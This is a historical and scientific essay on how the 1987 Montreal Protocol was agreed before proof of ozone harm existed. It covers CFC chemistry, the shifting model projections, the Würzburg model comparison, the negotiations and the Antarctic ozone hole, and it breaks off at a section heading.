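# Agreeing Ozone Controls Before Scientific Proof of Harm: the 1987 Montreal Protocol

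## Ozone, CFCs and what proof of harm would have meant

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that limits chemicals that can destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Representatives of 46 nations adopted it on 16 September 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, and 24 nations signed it that day, according to EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*. The signatories undertook to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of stable industrial chemicals, by the end of the century. The case for controls rested on chemistry and computer models. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, no instrument had recorded a rise in ultraviolet light at the ground, and most scientists regarded the newly discovered seasonal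 "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief US negotiator, described the evidence this way to a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*.

### The ozone layer and the chemicals

Ozone (O₃) is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two (O₂). Rowland (1995), in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, put it at about three of every ten million molecules in the atmosphere, with some 90 per cent of it in the stratosphere, between 10 and 50 kilometres up. Scientists usually track column ozone, the total amount above a point on the ground, in Dobson units. A hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. The global average is about 300 units, equivalent to a layer about three millimetres thick.

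Sunlight both creates and destroys ozone. Ultraviolet light with a wavelength below 242 nanometres (billionths of a metre) splits an O₂ molecule into two atoms, each of which can join another O₂ molecule to form ozone, O₃. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light and breaks apart, and the energy becomes heat, which is why the stratosphere grows warmer with height. Together, O₂ and O₃ block all sunlight below 290 nanometres. Some UV-B, the band from 290 to 320 nanometres, reaches the surface, and a thinner ozone layer lets more of it through. UV-B burns skin, damages DNA and can cause cancer.

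CFCs came out of a search for a safer refrigerator. Early home refrigerators ran on hazardous compounds such as methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and in 1928 industrial chemists produced a CFC that was neither flammable nor toxic, according to Albritton and Kuijpers (1999) in *Synthesis of the Reports*, a digest of the expert assessments made under the treaty. DuPont, the American chemical company, sold its version as Freon and then found that it was also an ideal propellant. By 1968 annual sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. Manufacturers also used CFCs to blow foam, as solvents and in air conditioning, where they knew of few alternatives. Yet over half of production went into uses that Albritton and Kuijpers class as lower-value, mostly personal-care sprays but also pesticides, noisemakers and toys. The treaty also covered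 halons, related compounds used in fire extinguishers. Halons contain bromine, which is many times more effective than chlorine at destroying ozone.

### The 1974 hypothesis

In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock, using a new and extremely sensitive detector, found CFC-11 (CCl₃F) in every air sample he tested on a voyage from England to Antarctica. The atmosphere held roughly as much of it as industry had ever made, so little or nothing was removing it. Starting from this finding, Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, set out in 1973 to learn where the molecules would end up. They published their answer in June 1974.

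Three processes remove most gases from the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured compounds such as chlorine gas, rain washes out compounds such as hydrogen chloride, and oxidation destroys almost anything that contains a carbon–hydrogen bond. None of these removes CFC-11, which is transparent to visible light, barely dissolves in water and contains no hydrogen. The same inertness that made it safe to use in a kitchen allows it to drift upward intact. It absorbs ultraviolet light only at wavelengths below about 220 nanometres, and oxygen and ozone block that light until the molecule reaches an altitude of 25 or 30 kilometres. There the light breaks the molecule apart and frees a chlorine atom (Cl).

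Almost every such atom reacts next with ozone, an outcome that Rowland put at about 1,000 times likelier than a reaction with methane. Two reactions then alternate:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and forms chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the ClO reacts with a free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine atom unchanged. Together, the two reactions turn one O₃ and one O into two O₂. Chlorine is a catalyst, so the cycle can repeat. It pauses when the chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Rowland estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*, a more recent account from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration,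 gives the number as "many thousands" over the atom's whole time in the stratosphere. By either estimate, small quantities matter, and the world was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, then at the University of Michigan, had worked out the same cycle slightly earlier. They were considering chlorine from volcanoes and rocket exhaust, and nobody knew of a large source at that height until Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as one.

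In 1974 all this was a deduction from laboratory measurements, and the evidence for it was scanty, as Physics Today put it in 1995. Nobody had yet measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. In 1975 two research groups sent up evacuated containers on balloons and found that CFC-11 thinned out with height just as Molina and Rowland had calculated, which showed that it reached the stratosphere and that sunlight broke it up there. Later measurements found ClO as well. These results confirmed the mechanism piece by piece, but none of them showed the predicted thinning of the ozone layer.

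The slow drift upward also sets the timescale. At any moment only a tiny fraction of CFC molecules are high enough for sunlight to destroy them, so the average molecule lasts for decades. The early calculations gave CFC-11 between 40 and 75 years and CFC-12, the other main CFC, between 75 and 150. By 1995 scientists could compare total releases with the amount still in the air, and the best estimates were 50 and 102 years. What follows for policy comes out of a simple balance. Let B be the amount of a CFC in the atmosphere, E the emissions per year and τ the average lifetime. Then

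dB/dt = E − B/τ

If emissions (E) fell to zero, the amount of each gas in the air (B) would shrink in proportion to e^(−t/τ), where τ is the gas's atmospheric lifetime. Fifty years after the last release, 37 per cent of the CFC-11 and 61 per cent of the CFC-12 would still be in the air. If E stayed constant, B would move towards a ceiling of Eτ, about a century's worth of emissions for CFC-12. Concentrations were still rising in 1987. In the northern hemisphere, CFC-11 had climbed from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 250.

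Damage to ozone therefore outlasts the emissions that cause it. The atmospheric load of ozone-destroying chemicals peaked around 2000, yet NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 Antarctic hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Unusual weather accounts for much of its size, but only because chlorine was present. NOAA expects the ozone layer to recover only later this century. A government that waited until it could measure the damage would have faced it for decades, with further damage as CFCs already released rose into the stratosphere.

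### Four things that proof could mean

Proof of harm could mean a measured loss of ozone, attribution of that loss to CFCs, a measured rise in ultraviolet light at the ground, or measured harm to people or crops. In mid-1987 scientists had only part of the first and none of the others.

In December 1986 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which convened the talks, gave negotiators a summary of the science. The *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (UNEP, 1986) reported that statistical analyses had so far found no significant trend in total ozone. Any such trend would have been small compared with natural variation. Readings at different altitudes suggested that ozone in the middle and upper stratosphere fell by 2–3 per cent between 1970 and 1980, but the result was sensitive to a correction for airborne particles, and most ozone lies lower down. The exception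 was Antarctica, where almost nobody lives. October ozone values there had dropped by about 40 per cent since 1957.

The lack of a global ozone trend was consistent with Molina and Rowland's theory, which predicted losses decades ahead. UNEP noted that when modellers took all the changing trace gases into account, their calculations for the same years also showed no significant change. The flat record was therefore evidence for neither sceptics nor advocates of controls.

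Attribution is a separate step, because ozone can fall for reasons unrelated to chlorine. The British team that found the Antarctic loss had suggested a link with rising CFCs, but UNEP told the negotiators that nobody had established the cause and that the implications for the rest of the world were therefore unknown. Elsewhere, according to Albritton and Kuijpers, scientists as of 1985 could not yet unequivocally distinguish any CFC-induced depletion from natural variation.

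A network of American ground stations had measured UV-B since 1974, and an early analysis of its data suggested a slight decrease rather than the increase expected from ozone loss. *Biologically effective ultraviolet radiation* (Scotto, Cotton, Urbach and colleagues, 1988), published five months after the signing, reported no increase between 1974 and 1985 and suggested that conditions in the lower atmosphere might screen out more UV-B than scientists had suspected. The meters turned out to be a better explanation, because the downward trend disappeared when a 1997 reanalysis allowed for their calibration histories, as the NOAA Air Resources Laboratory's *Interagency Program on Ultraviolet Radiation* reports. In 1987, nobody had yet shown that the record available to negotiators was too poor to settle whether UV-B was rising or falling.

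No one had measured harm to people or crops from a thinner ozone layer. Researchers had, however, linked UV-B to sunburn by 1922, to skin cancer by 1928 and to plant damage by 1965. This knowledge supported conditional estimates. The Press' *N.Z. signs pact to protect ozone layer* (1987), a newspaper report from the week after the signing, gave an estimate that each 1 per cent of depletion would raise the incidence of skin cancer by 4 per cent. Governments could use such estimates to judge how harmful ozone loss would be, but not whether it was under way.

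### Precaution, weak and strong

Restricting a product before such proof arrives is an act of precaution, a principle that has a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay. Its standard wording came five years after Montreal, in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a 1992 UN statement on environment and development. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Someone must still make the case that the threat is serious and the measure worth its cost. The strong form requires the seller to show that the product is safe. Russell Peterson, a former DuPont chemist who chaired the US Council on Environmental Quality, took this position on CFCs in 1976. "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty," he said, as quoted in Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol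 Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*.

The strong form would have done less than one might expect when CFCs first came on the market, because sellers cannot be asked to disprove a harm that nobody has thought of. Benedick told the Senate committee that CFCs had passed the customary industrial tests and that nobody had considered what might happen in the stratosphere. After 1974, the strong form would have required producers to disprove the hypothesis or stop selling, while the weak form required governments to weigh it against the value of CFCs. In 1976 Alexander Schmidt, who headed the US Food and Drug Administration, weighed the "negligible benefit" of the sprays against a possible catastrophe. His argument was persuasive for hairspray, which could use another propellant, but harder to extend to refrigeration, for which manufacturers had no ready substitute.

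The protocol is closer to the weak form. The parties say in the preamble that they are determined to take "precautionary measures", but they also accept that measures should rest on relevant scientific knowledge and take account of technical and economic considerations (text held by the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, 1990). Morris goes further and calls the treaty the first complete application of precaution to the global environment, on the ground that countries have since phased out over 98 per cent of the chemicals. But much of that phase-out happened after the evidence had come in, so it does not explain why governments signed in 1987.

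On the precautionary reading of the treaty, governments agreed controls because the risk was grave, without waiting for proof of harm. This reading appeared as early as January 1988, when Rachel's Hazardous Waste News told readers in *International Treaty Signed, to Save Earth's Protective Ozone* (1988) that nations had for the first time curbed dangerous chemicals before serious and irreversible damage occurred.

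### The main actors

Benedick became the best-known advocate of this reading. He took over as chief US negotiator in 1985 and later wrote a history of the talks, *Ozone Diplomacy*. Much of what follows relies on his account, which is that of a participant who favored one side. The United States had acted against CFC sprays in 1976 and wanted an international treaty to control the chemicals. By Benedick's account, the main opponent was the European Community, then made up of twelve states. The leading producers were DuPont in the United States and, in Europe, Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst. Benedick recalled that the US side once came across an official Community instruction on Atochem's letterhead. UNEP, under its executive director Mostafa Tolba, had been doing preparatory work since 1977, when it set up the scientific committee whose summary the negotiators received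 in December 1986.

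## The model projections behind the agreement, 1974 to September 1987

When UNEP sent negotiators its summary of the science in December 1986, the ozone loss that worried them was, outside Antarctica, still almost entirely a computer projection. To make such a projection, scientists assumed a path of emissions, calculated how much chlorine and bromine would reach the stratosphere, and then computed how much ozone would remain. They had been doing this for CFCs since 1974, and their estimates of ozone loss had ranged from about 2 per cent to almost 20 per cent.

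### The Academy's four estimates

The early models were one-dimensional, representing the atmosphere as a single vertical column without latitudes or seasons and assuming that air mixed by diffusing up and down. By convention, modellers held CFC emissions constant at a recent rate and ran the calculation to steady state, the point at which sunlight destroys each gas as fast as industry releases it. The atmosphere would take more than a century to reach steady state, so the results are estimates of eventual ozone loss, not forecasts for a particular year.

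The US National Academy of Sciences released its first two reports on CFCs on 13 September 1976, according to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977). It estimated an eventual ozone loss of 7.5 per cent. In 1979 it raised the estimate to 16.5 per cent and expected half of that loss within 30 years, as Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion*. UNEP's scientific committee estimated about 15 per cent that November. Estimates then fell, to perhaps 6 per cent in Cicerone's *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the Academy's 1982 report. The Academy's 1984 range was 2–4 per cent, according to Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, the modelling chapter of an international assessment published in early 1986.

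Changes in the modelled chemistry, rather than in emissions, caused most of these swings. Modellers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California repeated one calculation almost every year with CFC emissions fixed at the 1974 rate, and the predicted ozone loss still went from 14 per cent in 1975 to 7 in 1977, 19 in 1979 and 5 in 1981.

The first large correction came in 1976, when models began to include chlorine nitrate, a compound that forms when ClO combines with nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). Chlorine held in this compound does not destroy ozone, so including it lowered the projected loss.

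The rise of 1979 came from a reaction that involves no chlorine at all:

NO + HO₂ → NO₂ + OH

Laboratory measurements showed that the reaction of HO₂ with nitric oxide (NO) is much faster than chemists had assumed, which raised the amount of hydroxyl radical (OH) in the models. Hydroxyl increases the damage from CFCs in two ways. It releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride, which holds much of the chlorine in a form that does not destroy ozone. It also converts NO₂ into nitric acid, leaving less NO₂ to bind reactive chlorine.

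Between 1979 and 1982, corrections to the models lowered the projected ozone loss instead of raising it. Cicerone listed five revisions, including faster reactions of hydroxyl with nitric acid and with hydrogen peroxide, both of which consume hydroxyl. Together the revisions reduced the computed hydroxyl below 30 kilometres, which reduced the projected loss. They also brought the computed ClO at those heights closer to balloon measurements, which gave some reason to trust the new figure more than the old one. Johnston and colleagues found no large change in the calculations between 1982 and 1984. The Livermore result fell from 5 per cent to 4 over those years, and small revisions to several reaction rates then raised it to 7 in 1985.

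There were respectable grounds for doubting such estimates throughout this period. A 1979 British government report said that scientists understood too little for the estimates to mean much. The European Commission (1980) also drew on the report to say that other emissions, such as carbon dioxide, would probably offset part of the ozone loss. Cicerone himself wrote that he would not be surprised if the estimates kept oscillating. But the basic hypothesis had survived seven years of re-examination, and he saw no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly attack ozone at around 40 kilometres. The uncertainty was about lower altitudes, where most of the ozone is and where extra sunlight might create some ozone to replace what was lost above.

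### The assessment of 1985–86

Seven agencies, including UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and NASA, sponsored the international assessment. Johnston and colleagues set standard scenarios for its modelling chapter and asked each group to use the same reaction rates and sunlight, while keeping its own treatment of air movements. If CFC emissions stayed at 1980 rates and nothing else changed, the one-dimensional models projected an eventual ozone loss of 5–9 per cent, well above the range the Academy had given a year earlier.

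Other gases were changing, however. Methane ties up chlorine and also helps to form ozone in the lower atmosphere. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. At a chlorine level of 8 parts per billion, roughly what constant emissions would eventually produce, the models projected ozone losses of 3–9 per cent from chlorine alone. When modellers also doubled methane and carbon dioxide and raised nitrous oxide by a fifth, the results ranged from a loss of 5.2 per cent to a gain of 0.2 per cent.

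The assessment also tried to measure how much the remaining uncertainty in reaction rates affected the projections. Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass ran a model from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center 329 times, each with reaction rates chosen at random within their margins of error. With emissions constant at the 1985 rate, the average ozone loss was 6.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.5, giving a range of 0.7 to 11.7 per cent within one standard deviation. The most common result was a loss of only 2–3 per cent, but a tail of much larger losses pulled up the average. At three and a half times those emissions, the average loss was 31 per cent, plus or minus 17. The uncertainty in the chemistry therefore left room for negligible damage if emissions stayed constant, but not if they kept growing.

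Newer two-dimensional models included latitude, and they showed regional differences in ozone change that a global average hides. UNEP (1986), a short summary of the assessment for policymakers, reported that column ozone typically changed about four times as much at the pole as at the equator. In one run with no growth in CFC emissions, it reported, the loss at 80 degrees north reached 11 per cent in spring by 2030. That run held carbon dioxide constant, so it probably overstated the loss.

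Measurements could not yet settle whether the models were right. The flat record of total ozone was no evidence against them. The largest reported fall came from an ultraviolet instrument on the Nimbus 4 satellite. Donald Heath reported in 1981 that its readings showed a drop of nearly 9 per cent in ozone near 40 kilometres between 1971 and 1977, several times the fall that ground stations suggested. Other researchers questioned whether the instrument had stayed stable through its seven years of readings, since a slow drift in its sensor would look the same as a slow change in ozone.

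The ground record also had a weakness, because its instruments measure all the ozone overhead, including ozone that pollution creates near the surface. By one calculation that Cicerone cited, aircraft exhaust could have raised total ozone in the northern hemisphere by 1.5 per cent during the 1970s, enough to hide an equal loss in the stratosphere. Scientists therefore could not use the flat ground trend to rule out a small decline, or the satellite data to establish one.

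### From constant emissions to growth

The usual assumption of constant emissions had suited the decade after 1974, when falling sales of spray cans offset growth in other uses, but by 1986 it looked doubtful. Companies reporting to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, made 312,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 382,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1984, more than 7 per cent above the totals in 1983 and close to the level of 1977. Sales of spray cans had stopped falling, while other uses had kept growing. Concentrations of several minor chlorine compounds, including the solvent CFC-113, were rising by 7–10 per cent a year.

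UNEP's committee set out three growth scenarios for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and assumed that the other gases would keep rising at their current rates. If emissions stayed at the 1980 level, global column ozone would stay essentially unchanged. Emissions growth of 1.5 per cent a year would reduce it by less than 3 per cent over 70 years. Growth of 3 per cent a year would reduce it by 10 per cent over the same period, and the loss would be accelerating by then. Compounding accounts for much of the difference, because over 70 years emissions almost triple at 1.5 per cent annual growth and increase nearly eightfold at 3 per cent.

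The case for a treaty thus grew stronger without any discovery in chemistry. It also came to depend on sales of refrigerators, foam and solvents in the middle of the next century, which atmospheric scientists knew little about. In its document, UNEP called the choice of scenario for the trace gases crucial. The reassuring result for constant emissions depended on such assumptions as much as the alarming one did. It required methane to keep rising by 1 per cent a year, and nobody fully understood why methane was rising. Methane lasts only about ten years in the air, so if it levelled off, its protection would fade long before the chlorine did.

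Governments, companies and campaigners argued over these projections at a workshop that Benedick chaired in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) summarises the papers. The CFC manufacturers' research panel presented a calculation that seemed to support waiting. If emissions doubled by 2008 and then returned to the 1984 level, the eventual change in ozone would be small and much the same as if emissions had never risen. Someone asked whether this meant that no action was necessary yet, but participants found that hard to conclude. The calculation did show that the changes were reversible, but only if governments could later halve CFC use after more people had come to depend on it.

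John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued the opposite. CFCs last so long that the world would have to cut emissions by 85 per cent just to stop concentrations from rising. If the atmosphere could safely hold only a limited amount of chlorine, using CFCs in spray cans now would reduce the amount that could safely be used later in refrigerators, which might need them.

James Hammitt of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared the cost of regulating immediately with that of waiting five to ten years for better science, with both policies designed to give the same environmental protection. Under a broad range of assumptions, immediate controls were cheaper if the chance that cuts would eventually be necessary exceeded about 30 to 50 per cent. By this reasoning, a government could justify immediate controls without thinking the projections were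 probably right, as long as it gave them a substantial chance. The threshold depended on the discount rate and the expected growth in demand, and several participants at Leesburg thought long-term forecasts of CFC use were extremely uncertain.

### The Würzburg comparison

By the second session of the Vienna Group, in February 1987, the projections were in dispute. The United States had circulated an EPA analysis of how various controls would affect ozone. It came from a single simplified model, and other delegations could not tell how reliable it was. Tolba said later that the Europeans and Americans went home with quite different predictions, and that he feared the scientific debate would become an excuse for doing nothing.

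UNEP therefore brought the modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. Seven experts attended: Guy Brasseur of Belgium, Ivar Isaksen of Norway, Geoff Jenkins of Britain, and Malcolm Ko, Dak Sze, Robert Watson and Donald Wuebbles of the United States. Peter Usher of UNEP chaired the meeting. The meeting's findings are in UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987).

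They compared five models. Three were conventional one-dimensional models from Livermore, the American firm AER and Brasseur's institute. Isaksen's Oslo model was two-dimensional. The fifth, by Peter Connell at Livermore, was a simplified version of the laboratory's one-dimensional model, fast enough to run every case. All five used the same emissions and the same rise in carbon dioxide, with methane growing by 0.017 parts per million a year and nitrous oxide by 0.2 per cent a year. They assumed that, without controls, use of the ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by an average of 2.5 per cent a year from 1985 to 2050 and then stop growing.

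The EPA had prepared nine emission cases from the chairman's draft of the treaty. They differed in the chemicals covered, the depth of the cuts and the share of developed countries' use that complied with the cuts. In the first eight, use in developing countries could keep growing.

| Case | Chemicals controlled | Limit for developed countries | Compliance there | CFC-11 emissions in 2050 (million kg; 298 in 1985) |
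|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CFC-11, CFC-12 | Freeze at 1986 level | 80% | 990 |
| 2 | As case 1, with faster methane growth | Freeze | 80% | 990 |
| 3 | CFC-11, CFC-12 | Freeze | 100% | 834 |
| 4 | CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113 | Freeze | 80% | 991 |
| 5 | CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113 | Cut of 25% | 80% | 901 |
| 6 | The three CFCs and two halons | Cut of 50% | 80% | 844 |
| 7 | As case 6, with faster methane growth | Cut of 50% | 80% | 844 |
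| 8 | The three CFCs and two halons | Cut of 50% | 100% | 657 |
| 9 | Eight chlorine and bromine compounds | Worldwide freeze from 1990 | Complete | Held at 1990 level |

In case 1, a freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 with 80 per cent compliance, the models projected a global column ozone loss of 1.7–3.3 per cent by 2020 and 6.1–10.2 per cent by 2050. Isaksen's model gave the largest losses and Connell's the smallest. In case 9, the true global freeze, the projected loss by 2050 was under 2 per cent. The experts' summary gave that figure for a freeze on three CFCs and two halons, but case 9 also held emissions of CFC-22 and two chlorinated solvents constant, and these were otherwise projected to grow severalfold.

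The negotiators could compare the effects of a 2 per cent and a 10 per cent ozone loss using the rule of thumb that ultraviolet radiation at the ground rises by about twice the percentage of ozone lost (Los Angeles Times, 1986). One prediction discussed at Leesburg was that a 1 per cent loss would cause 20,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

It may seem odd that a freeze could lead to a loss of 10 per cent. The explanation is arithmetic. Growth of 2.5 per cent a year for the 65 years from 1985 to 2050 multiplies use by 1.025⁶⁵, or about 5. Set total use in 1985 at 1, and suppose that four-fifths of it stays frozen while one-fifth escapes and keeps growing:

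0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8

Total use still rises by about 80 per cent. If the rule requires a halving and the same fifth of the market ignores it, total use is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, or 40 per cent above the starting point. A freeze that everybody obeys keeps it at 1. On these assumptions, a freeze with full participation would do more for the ozone layer by 2050 than a halving that a fifth of the market ignored.

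Case 1 was more pessimistic than this calculation because it also let use in developing countries grow, towards a ceiling of two and a half times the world average per person. As a result, CFC-11 emissions more than tripled, from 298 million kilograms to 990 million. Case 3 assumed that every developed country obeyed the 50 per cent cut, and emissions still reached 834 million kilograms in 2050, more than double the 1985 level. Almost all of that rise came from developing countries, to which the EPA attributed about a quarter of CFC-11 use in 1985.

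The experts called the growth in developing countries possibly the most questionable assumption of all and asked for simpler scenarios. UNEP circulated the results in an addendum on 24 April. Two of the new runs assumed that use of the main chemicals was frozen in the developed world and grew by 3 per cent a year elsewhere. They differed only in whether developing countries started with 25 per cent or 10 per cent of world use. By the same arithmetic as before, total use in 2050 would be about 2.5 times that of 1985 with the 25 per cent share and 1.6 times with the 10 per cent share. Nobody had good enough statistics to say which share was more accurate.

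### How much the agreement between models was worth

The models' results for case 1 agreed to within about 30 per cent, but the experts warned that this did not mean they were accurate. The models treated chemistry and radiation in similar ways, so an error in the shared chemistry would shift all the results up or down together, as the swings of the previous decade had shown. The experts wrote that no model had yet been adequately validated against the real atmosphere, not even against the present distribution of ozone, and that none had predicted the Antarctic hole.

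The comparison was also limited. The five models had only four of the nine cases in common, and two of the models came from the same laboratory, one a simplified version of the other. Two of the five left out bromine chemistry, which became important in the projections towards 2050 because of the assumed boom in halons.

The experts named the choice of scenario as the largest single uncertainty in the studies they examined, and their results support this for the cases they ran. The highest loss projected by any model in case 1 was less than twice the lowest, while the loss changed by a factor of three or more between case 1 and case 9. Comparing the models with identical inputs could not reduce the uncertainty about scenarios, but it showed that European and American models did not lead to different advice and that much of the quarrel in Vienna had been about assumptions. Because unexpected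 changes might still occur, the experts suggested that the treaty might need a provision for a prompt response.

### Geneva, April 1987

The results reached the negotiators less than three weeks later, at the Vienna Group's third session. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records Tolba telling the session that each modeller had run all nine scenarios with very similar results, so it was no longer possible to oppose regulation on the ground of scientific dissent. The modelling groups did agree with one another, but Tolba did not mention their warning that they might all be wrong. Usher did mention the limits of the models, and told delegates that they could now use one representative model to test any proposal.

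A scientific subgroup of the delegations generally endorsed the Würzburg conclusions and added that every scenario, including the global freeze, led to an ozone loss of at least 1 per cent. Representatives of the European CFC industry then disputed two of the inputs, the growth rates and the share of production that developing countries used. An EPA official thought the growth rates for halons and for developing countries were too low.

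The subgroup's clearest influence was on the list of chemicals. It rated each by its ozone-depleting potential, the amount of ozone a kilogram destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-12 scored 1, CFC-113 scored 0.8 and halon-1301 scored a provisional 10, so the 10 million kilograms of that halon produced each year counted for as much as 100 million kilograms of CFC-11. When these scores were multiplied by production, CFC-11 and CFC-12 accounted for 70 per cent of the predicted loss and CFC-113 for another 12 per cent. Controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would encourage manufacturers to switch to related chemicals that did similar damage. By the end of the session there was general consensus on freezing CFC-113 as well and on counting the chemicals together, though the European Community cautioned that its proposals still covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12.

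The models' influence on the proposed percentage cuts is harder to trace. Tolba wanted a freeze in 1990, then cuts of 20 per cent every two years, down to zero. The United States also sought to eliminate most uses eventually. The Community offered a freeze and one automatic cut of 20 per cent, which it defended as the strictest limit that the largest possible number of countries would accept. Its representative argued that going further would be pointless if major producers then refused to sign. The risk of leakage to countries outside the treaty gives this argument some force, whatever commercial interest lay behind it. Japan likewise warned that few countries could support strict measures, cited the scientific uncertainty, and complained that it had not been invited to Würzburg.

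However, UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the February session shows that the Community had already accepted an early freeze and said that some reduction could be a desirable precaution. In April it credited its further shift to the chairman's draft text and did not mention the modellers. The Würzburg meeting probably made it harder to use the science as a reason to resist controls, but there is little sign in the record that it persuaded anyone of a particular figure.

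West Germany went furthest in arguing that the decision should not wait for proof. Its representative acknowledged that science had not established a strict causal link between CFC emissions and harm to human health, but said that, because of the long delays, such a link would in all probability be proved only when it was too late for efficient countermeasures. The delegates left Geneva having agreed on a 20 per cent cut to follow the freeze. A further 30 per cent cut remained in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text not yet agreed.

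### What governments agreed in September

The treaty included both steps. From mid-1989 developed countries were to hold their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels. They were to cut both by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. The 50 per cent cut would not take effect if a two-thirds majority of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided against it. Halons were subject only to a freeze, from 1992. Developing countries with low consumption could delay the controls for ten years if they stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person a year. The Würzburg cases had allowed for growth to 0.5 kilograms.

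In the preamble, the parties promise precautionary measures with the "ultimate objective" of eliminating the substances that deplete ozone, but they make elimination depend on developments in scientific knowledge. Article 6 requires them to assess the controls in 1990, and at least every four years after that, in the light of current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. The first assessment was due before any cut, so governments that doubted the projections could sign knowing that they would look at the evidence again first. Governments that thought the treaty too weak could expect a chance to strengthen it.

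Opinions differed on whether a 50 per cent cut was enough. The nearest Würzburg cases, 6 to 8, had still shown what the experts called significant depletion, mainly because they assumed growth in developing countries. But Colin Moynihan, a British environment minister, told Parliament on 29 October that the agreed measures would be adequate to avoid any significant loss of global ozone, citing Britain's expert review group and "our current knowledge" (Hansard, 1987). Later measurements showed that the models underlying that knowledge had predicted too little loss.

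## The unexplained Antarctic hole and its place in the talks, 1985 to 1987

The largest ozone loss measured by 1987 was over Antarctica, where no model had predicted it. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported it in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* in May 1985, more than two years before the signing. Negotiators therefore had a dramatic observation with no agreed cause, but in their official sessions they based their arguments almost entirely on the projected global loss.

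### The record from Halley Bay

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin worked for the British Antarctic Survey, whose station at Halley Bay stands on an ice shelf at about 75 degrees south. The Survey had measured ozone there regularly since 1957, as Farman reported in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977). Its instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. Let L be the logarithm of the ratio between the two intensities at the ground, and L₀ the same quantity above the atmosphere. Leaving aside scattering by air and dust, column ozone X is

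X = (L₀ − L) / (Δα · μ)

where Δα is the difference in how strongly ozone absorbs the two wavelengths and μ is the length of the light's slanting path through the ozone layer relative to a vertical one. Operators on the ground have to infer L₀ for each instrument, and an error in it shifts every reading, so a change of instrument can look like a change in ozone. Farman found inconsistencies of this kind in the 1970s and recalculated the whole series to remove them. That care paid off later. The atmospheric scientist David Fahey, whom Sussman interviewed for *Closing the Ozone Hole*, remembered that it made the 1985 result hard to dismiss as an anomaly.

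Observers at Halley can use the instrument only from late August to mid-April, when the Sun is up, and readings taken with the Sun very low are less accurate. *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985*, a data set from NERC, Britain's environmental research council, gives the main observing period as 6 September to 6 April. October, when the ozone loss is greatest, is well within that period.

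Shanklin joined the Survey in 1977 to work through a backlog of handwritten readings (Kuthunur, 2025, *How the World Mobilized to Shrink the Hole in the Ozone Layer*). He found that spring ozone had declined steadily since the late 1970s. By 1984 the layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, from the British research funding body UKRI. Other sources give a loss of 30 or 40 per cent, probably because they compare different months and years. Shanklin at first thought the decline might be peculiar to Antarctica and of purely scientific interest.

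One-dimensional models set up for 30 degrees north had suggested that total ozone would change little for at least a decade, and people often accepted such results by default as global estimates. The Antarctic readings published by Farman and colleagues showed that this was a mistake. The team found no apparent change in the circulation of the lower stratosphere, so they looked for a chemical cause. They suggested that the extreme cold from midwinter until several weeks after the spring equinox made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to rising chlorine, mainly through the chlorine's effect on the balance between two nitrogen oxides. They also plotted the fall in ozone against the rise in CFCs, and the two curves matched well. But many other things had changed steadily since the 1970s, so the match could not establish that CFCs were responsible.

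### Whether NASA's software had thrown the readings away

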